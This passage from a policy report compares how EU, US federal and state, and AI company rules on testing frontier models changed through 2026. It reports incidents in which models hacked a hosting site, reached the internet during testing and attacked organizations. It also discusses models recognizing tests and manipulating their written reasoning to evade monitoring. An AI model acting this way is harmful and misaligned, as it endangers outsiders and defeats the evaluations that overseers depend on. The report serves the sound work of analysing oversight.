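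| Narrowed | Machinery | High-risk duties from 2 August 2027 | Moved to machinery law, with matching requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Narrowed | Safety parts of products | A broader definition | Leaves out functions such as convenience, unless a failure would endanger people or property |
| Narrowed | Staff's AI literacy | Companies ensure a sufficient level, from 2 February 2025 | Companies support its development, from 27 July 2026 |
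| Deleted | Registration of systems judged not high-risk | A longer form | Two items removed |
| Deleted | Codes of practice | The Commission could approve them by a formal legal act | It publishes an assessment instead |
| Left alone | Models with systemic risk | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The same |
| Added | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | From 2 December 2026 |
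| Added | AI Office supervision of AI systems | Systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Also systems from the same corporate group or in very large online platforms, with new inspection powers |

Parliament and the governments replaced the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the dates are the latest that the Commission's plan would have allowed. The standards may still not be ready by then, so companies could use the same argument to seek another delay in 2027.

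The amendments weakened the AI literacy duty, which had been in force for almost 18 months. Companies had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they only have to support its development. The legislators' reason was that the stricter duty burdened small companies and did not suit every business. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, says that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is true of the testing duties but not of AI literacy.

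### What the AI Office has done since August

The duties on advanced models faced a serious test just as enforcement began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

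The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the office could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

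So far the AI Office has mainly asked companies questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The last two questions directly concern whether evaluators have any influence. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

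It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. There is no public sign yet that it has tested a model itself, ordered a change or fined anyone.

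An investigation would have to settle whether the Act applies to these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would mean little for the most advanced models if it didn't cover such tests. But if it does cover them, a company would have no duty under the Act to control a model during testing, when the model can already attack outsiders, as happened in the summer.

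The office may also be too small to check companies' answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the annual budget.

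### Scoring the original and amended Act

| Dimension | Original Act | Amended Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | High-risk systems and the most advanced models | The same models, but fewer products, and more systems exempt because they were on the market before the rules began | Weaker |
| What is tested and how often | High-risk systems before sale and after major changes; advanced models for systemic risks, at no fixed interval | The same tests, but those for high-risk systems start 12 or 16 months later | Later |
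| Who tests | Mostly the provider; outside bodies for some biometric systems and products; outside evaluators for models only under the Code | The same, but the Commission takes charge of outside assessments for systems that the AI Office supervises | Slightly stronger |
| Who can stop use | National authorities for most systems; the Commission for models | The same, with more systems under the AI Office | Slightly stronger |
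| What follows from non-compliance | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover for most breaches | The same, plus daily penalties from the AI Office, but lower maximum fines for some mid-sized companies | Mixed |

### Whether a delay is erosion

Postponing the high-risk duties was a rollback, but of a protection that had not yet taken effect. When a bank stops validating its models, it loses a check that has caught errors before. Nobody knows what the high-risk assessments would have caught, so neither side had a record to cite. Legislators mostly argued that the duties were not ready, and they left the content of the tests largely unchanged. That makes the delay easier to defend than the US decision to drop the annual review, which banks already knew how to do.

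The delay will permanently exempt some systems, however, because the Act doesn't cover high-risk systems already on the market when its rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in October 2026 would have needed an assessment before launch under the old dates. Under the new dates, the company can keep selling it without one after December 2027, even to new customers, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption, but it rewards companies that launch early and change their products little. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

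A delay can also turn into a permanent exemption, as it did for the smallest companies under US audit law. A duty that hasn't started has few defenders, since no assessment firm earns fees from it yet. If the EU's standards arrive and the duties begin in December 2027, the delay will look like time to prepare. A second postponement would be good evidence that the rules are weakening, especially if the standards were ready by then.

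The Commission proposed its amendments less than 16 months after the Act entered into force, so fading memories of a disaster can't explain them. The concentrated-costs explanation fits better, because companies were soon to face large bills while the people the rules would protect had not yet benefited. The Act was a binding regulation, but that did not prevent the amendments, and the whole process took only eight months. However, because Parliament and the governments had to agree, opponents of the amendments won back the registration duty and kept AI literacy as a duty on companies.

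The duties on advanced models, which escaped delay, fall on only a few companies, most of them American, so European industry had less reason to fight them. They also did not depend on the missing standards, because the Code of Practice had been ready since July 2025. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic can't explain why these duties escaped delay, because the legislators made their deal in May and OpenAI didn't disclose its breach until July.

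## US federal and state rules on testing AI models

The EU kept its requirements for the most advanced models, but the US president revoked the closest federal equivalent in January 2025. The federal government brought back voluntary versions in 2026 under the same president.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more made the same promise that September (White House, 2023).

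In October 2023 President Biden made part of this promise mandatory. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The order applied to companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take almost five months to do that many. The companies had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

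The order did not make companies hire outside testers, and no official could block a release because of a bad test result. CGTN (2026) described it as "already a light-touch approach". In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on his own authority on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty after less than 15 months.

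The government's testing body survived the change. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release, and it published results for one model from each company that year. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI remained the industry's main contact for voluntary tests. This redirection of an existing body resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

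### Government review returns in June 2026

The federal government returned to reviewing models before release because of concern about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model had worried officials in Washington and Brussels since its launch in April 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). In May Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. He signed an order less than two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported.

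The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Because those partners get the model before the public does, the government may see it earlier than news reports suggested when they described the period as 30 days before public release.

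PPC Land wrote that the new process closely mirrors the one Trump had revoked. It goes further by letting agencies examine a model themselves instead of reading the developer's results. But it covers only hacking and is voluntary for developers. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) wrote that the order put the government into the development pipeline "for the first time", although the AI Safety Institute had tested unreleased models in 2024.

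Because the process is secret, it is hard to tell whether it is weakening. The White House reviewed the voluntary framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). A month later the framework was still unpublished, and a coalition asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, because they could help hackers. But if the NSA raised the threshold so that fewer models qualified, nobody outside the process would know.

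### What the White House Accord asks of companies

The White House Accord of 29 September covers more risks than the June order. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump posted the two-page text on his social media platform. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight:

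1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
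4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. The Accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. It apparently doesn't specify what auditors may see either, so a company could give one auditor access to the model and another only a written description of its controls. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the Accord states no duty to publish it or send it to the government. None of the four layers lets an auditor delay a release. The Accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

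On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies may also hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, and each company sets the standards for its own audit.

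The Accord's auditors also have a different job from bank validators. If a company bars models from reaching the internet during testing, an auditor might check 40 tests and find that the connection was open in three. That finding would be useful and, given this year's incidents, important. But an auditor could find all 40 connections closed and still not know whether the model can help somebody build a weapon, because learning that requires testing the model. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows for such testing but doesn't require it. The 2023 promise more directly committed companies to external testing of the systems themselves.

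Opinions of the Accord partly reflect the interests of the people giving them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the Accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, with some questions left open. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, considers the lack of any check on the auditors a giant loophole (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who can do this work. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports her point, since Congress subjected company auditors to oversight.

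### "Super Intelligence" as a federal term

On the day of the Accord, Trump also told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the change affects only the name, because Executive Order 14434 gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI and leaves earlier statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have been slow to switch and that some were still writing "AI" in December.

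The next step, a new definition for Congress to enact, could matter more for testing. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). AI companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. If Congress adopted something close to that meaning, laws that now cover ordinary hiring and lending tools could stop covering them, though copying the current definition would leave their coverage unchanged.

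### The audit clause in California and New York

State legislators tried to make outside audits compulsory two years before the Accord. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor, but the bill set rules on points the Accord leaves open. Auditors would have had access to unredacted documents where they needed them, and would have had to list any violations in their reports. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of each report and give the state attorney general access to the full one.

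Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, two years before the Accord. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Widening the bill to cover smaller models would have met that objection equally well.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A July draft would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, and legislators removed that clause before passing the bill in September. The law Newsom signed requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess its risks, though a company that used none can comply by reporting that.

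New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause. The bill required a yearly outside audit in early 2025, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December did not. Hochul also negotiated away a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law does create an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks, to oversee developers. That gives the law something like the examiners who made the bank guidance effective.

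As with the EU's high-risk duties, these cuts came before the audits could begin, so neither side had an audit record to cite. SB 53 may still lead to more outside testing if buyers and insurers read the disclosures and avoid companies that rely only on their own tests. How California carries out the law will also affect AI governance elsewhere, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026).

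### Colorado and the federal attempt to override state law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies using such systems would have had to assess their effects at least once a year, but they would have done this themselves, with no independent audit. The law was due to start in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026, before the original duties had applied to anyone, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments and relies on notices, explanations and human review of decisions. The EU's high-risk rules have also been postponed, and they too could be weakened before they apply.

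Republicans in Washington have tried to block state AI laws altogether. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After further attempts in Congress failed, Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 that directed several agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. California's and Colorado's laws were among the likely targets, according to Potomac Law's *A Major Shift in US AI Governance Is Underway*.

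Congress or a court can override a state law, but an executive order can't. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House proposed legislation in 2026 that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but it had not become law by July. California was still putting SB 53 into effect in November.

If Congress replaces the state laws with a federal statute that has its own testing duty, that statute could be harder to remove than the state laws are. If Congress overrides the state laws and leaves only the Accord, unenforceable promises by companies would replace duties that states can enforce.

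### Scoring the federal and state rules

| Dimension | 2023 order | June 2026 order | White House Accord | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a public computing threshold | Volunteers whose models pass a secret hacking threshold | Six companies that signed | Weaker |
| What is tested and how often | Results of red-team tests, reported during development | Hacking ability, shortly before release | Controls on hacking, biological, chemical and alignment risks; no fixed interval | Mixed |
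| Who tests | The developer | The government | An internal team and an outside auditor the company hires | Stronger |
| Who can stop use | Only the developer | Only the developer | Only the developer, with a board committee watching | Slightly stronger |
| What follows from non-compliance | Possible penalties under the Defense Production Act | Nothing | Nothing in law | Weaker |

The state rules moved in the opposite direction on outside testing.

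| Dimension | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most expensive models | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Similar to SB 53 | Companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending |
| What is tested and how often | Risk of critical harm before release, and compliance every year | Catastrophic risk before release, under the company's own framework | Similar to SB 53 | Discrimination every year in the 2024 text; no yearly assessment since 2026 |
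| Who tests | The developer, then an outside auditor | The developer, which discloses any outside help | The developer | The company using the system |
| Who can stop use | A court, if the attorney general sued | Only the developer | Only the developer | Only the company |
| What follows from non-compliance | Fines of up to 10 percent of training costs for a first violation, mainly after harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Lawsuits by the attorney general |

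For a model that cost $200 million in computing, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $20 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047 never took effect, so SB 53 made California's rules stricter than they had been.

### Why duties returned without a crisis like 2008

A change of government can't explain the federal reversal, because Trump both revoked the 2023 order and signed the two agreements that partly replaced it. The attention theory explains it better if it also covers smaller alarms. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments, and all three signed the Accord. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times'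 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

These incidents came too late to explain the June order, which followed concern about what Mythos could do. Early access was also useful to officials because the order lets the government help choose which partners get a powerful model first, so those partners can repair their software before attackers have similar tools. Security agencies therefore benefit directly from pre-release testing and, unlike a bank's validators, do not work for the companies they test. They may defend the process for that reason, but only for the risks that concern them. Testing for discrimination has no similar defender in Washington, and Colorado has dropped its yearly assessments.

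Companies had their own reasons to accept outside checks. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Those talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The companies may have been worried by their own models, or they may have expected rules and preferred to write them. The Accord allows for its measures to become law eventually, but a law would be easier to dismiss as unnecessary if the audits seemed to be working.

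Whether this counts as recovery depends on what happens after the auditors arrive. The Accord has no penalty, but neither did the 2011 bank guidance, and examiners still got banks to act on it. The Accord's closest equivalent to those examiners is the "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group got the companies to agree to dates, which the text of the Accord did not do. It has no stated right to read an audit, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that it also has to reconcile a divided Cabinet.

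Federal policy now provides, on paper, for outside scrutiny, which the 2023 order never required, but it has not put companies back under a duty. The first evidence of how this works in practice will come at the 31 December deadline. A company that gives an outside auditor access to its models, and then delays a release because of what the auditor finds, would be doing more than the revoked order required. If one of the six companies misses the deadline and the task force lets it pass, the other five will have less reason to keep paying for audits.

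## AI companies' own safety frameworks

A bank writes an internal policy on which models its staff must validate and who may approve them, and examiners check whether the bank follows it. The leading AI companies have similar policies for models that could cause a catastrophe. Each company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and describes what it will do when a model reaches them. But no examiner reviews these policies, and the companies can rewrite them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI address legal requirements in separate documents, and their original policies are still voluntary.

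### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for most of the changes.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Quarterly tests left too little time for thorough ones | Weaker |
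| October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Such models could outpace its ability to assess them | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft mattered little to the threats in question | Weaker |
| February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to hold back a model until it has adequate safeguards | One careful company cannot keep total risk low if its rivals race ahead | Weaker |
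| February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | More openness and accountability | Stricter |
| April 2026 | A trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Threshold for automated research not met if overall progress is steady, even when AI speeds it up dramatically | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration | Weaker |

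The longer testing interval is arguably a correction, because Anthropic had a problem with the shorter one. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. However, it extended the interval by three months, which is much longer than the delay.

The most important change is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with comparable models have strong safeguards,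 it will wait until its own are as good. A close race in which one rival lacks strong safeguards seems at least as likely. The policy requires no delay in that case, although Anthropic may still choose to delay.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, defends the change on balance, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. However, the old wording also gave Anthropic employees something to cite if they wanted to stop a release, just as the 2011 guidance once did for bank validators.

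The July change is easy to miss. If a chip shortage halved the pace of AI progress while AI systems working alongside human researchers doubled it, the overall pace would stay the same, so this part of the threshold would not apply. Anthropic argued that progress would then probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. But the company would also have become far more dependent on AI for its research, and progress could accelerate soon after the shortage ended.

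### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The first version called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties testing to planned deployments instead. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted to focus more sharply on the most important risks and strengthen the requirements for reducing them.

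OpenAI dropped persuasion, one of the four original risk categories, in that revision. It said persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, an argument Mowshowitz found "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The revision was stricter about models that pursue unintended goals while the company uses them internally, a risk the first version barely mentioned, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

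In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has risk tiers for four dangers, including "harmful manipulation", which the Code also lists. It therefore covers, at least in part, a category that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary policy.

Google DeepMind has also weakened some parts of its Frontier Safety Framework and strengthened others. In May 2024 the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In February 2025 it replaced those figures with a promise to test "regularly", but it also recommended security levels for each capability threshold. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

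All three companies had a clause about rivals by April 2025. Anthropic put one in a footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). OpenAI would first have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. GovAI raised its worry about imitation after Anthropic's rivals already had such clauses.

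These clauses make each company's promises depend on what the others do. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10 percent chance of cutting its safeguards in a given year. If their policies were unconditional, each company's chance would stay at 10 percent. If the clauses let each company follow the first to move, there is about a 27 percent chance that all three will be allowed to loosen their safeguards. The companies argue that a lone holdout would lose customers and influence without making the world safer. This is plausible if the holdout's models are no safer than the ones that would replace them.

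### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, internal experts write the risk report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

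The officer shares the final decision, which is more formal power than most bank validators have. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had the competence and influence that effective challenge requires but not the independence, because he helped lead the work he was judging and owned part of the company. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

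OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. A board committee can overrule the leaders. Google DeepMind uses internal safety councils. The people who challenge a release at these companies mostly work for the executives who want it. JPMorgan's model reviewers were in a similar position in 2012.

In the best documented case of restraint, which is recent, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect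 it from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later models.

Earlier that month, just before its stock market debut, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The delay may have been connected to this, though Amodei described it as a precaution. Either way, nine months after giving up its unconditional promise to hold back, Anthropic still did so. Its practice was stricter than its written policy, which is evidence against the idea that weaker wording always leads to weaker protection. The delay is weaker evidence of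 effective challenge, because the chief executive announced it and there is no public sign that anyone had to overrule him.

OpenAI's clearest case began on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its highest threshold for hacking. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. By September it had paused some development, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). It later released Astra. To judge the advisory group's influence, we would need to know which safeguards OpenAI added in between and who insisted on them.

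### What outside reviewers get to see

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed these companies more often than most outsiders. In April 2025 it said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. It had better access to GPT-5 that summer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's results might be misleading, and that the answers made METR more confident in those results. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 METR also examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

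This access has led to real disagreement. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. METR therefore influenced what Anthropic wrote, which is easier than influencing which models it released.

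External review has limited influence because a warning that takes almost four months to confirm comes too late to delay a release. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after that date. METR agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

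Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Even then, the reviewers get the report after the chief executive has approved it. The trust can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. The policy is stricter about reviewers' independence. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend on it and similar companies for their revenue. The White House Accord has no such rule for its auditors.

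Reviewers who work inside the company could solve the timing problem. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had begun, and he wants legislation to require it. Examiners at the largest banks work in a similar way, but they have a regulator's authority, while Anthropic can end its arrangement.

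### Scoring the frameworks

| Dimension | Anthropic since 2023 | OpenAI since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Its most capable models, including some it uses only internally. Largely unchanged | Its most capable models, with more attention to internal use. Stronger |
| What is tested and how often | Catastrophic risks, with a report every three to six months in place of quarterly tests. Weaker | Severe harms before deployment, without the old trigger for more computing; persuasion dropped. Weaker |
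| Who tests | The company, with much more outside review. Stronger | The company, with outsiders it invites. Largely unchanged |
| Who can stop use | The chief executive and the risk officer, with fewer situations in which they must. Weaker | The company's leaders, whom a board committee can overrule; looser if a rival moves first. Slightly weaker |
| What follows from non-compliance | Nothing in law under the voluntary policy, but better channels for staff to report breaches. Slightly stronger | Nothing in law under the voluntary policy. Unchanged |

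### When the tests lose meaning

A company's safeguards can lapse even while its policy stays in place, sometimes by accident. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic went 11 months without running those filters on 133 million exchanges with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, it also judged the risk to be worse than it had in February.

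Drift is harder to notice, because everyone does what the policy requires. Suppose a company promises to run the same 50 research tasks on every new model. The first model completes 25, the second 48 and the third 49. The company has kept its promise, but the last result is little evidence of how much more capable the third model is. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have reached this point, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Six months earlier, the company had warned that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required more subjective judgments than it would like.

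Harder tests take a lot of skilled people's time. METR measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported lengths of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Timing one person on 50 tasks of 27 hours each would take 1,350 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. At the reported rate, the length of task models can complete would more than quadruple over those eight months.

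The same trend weakens fixed reporting intervals. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in six months, the longest gap Anthropic allows between risk reports. Task length also roughly doubled between the July cutoff of Anthropic's August report and METR's review.

Models can also recognize tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 2 percent of other situations. If it recognized none of 500 tests, the company would expect to see ten cases of misbehavior. If it recognized 90 percent of them, the company would expect to see one, and would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

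Companies have tried to address the problem by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers this less reliable than it used to be, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He says this is partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing it out. If he is right, a promise to monitor a model's reasoning would protect less each year even if its wording stayed the same.

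### The proposal to limit perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a common measure.

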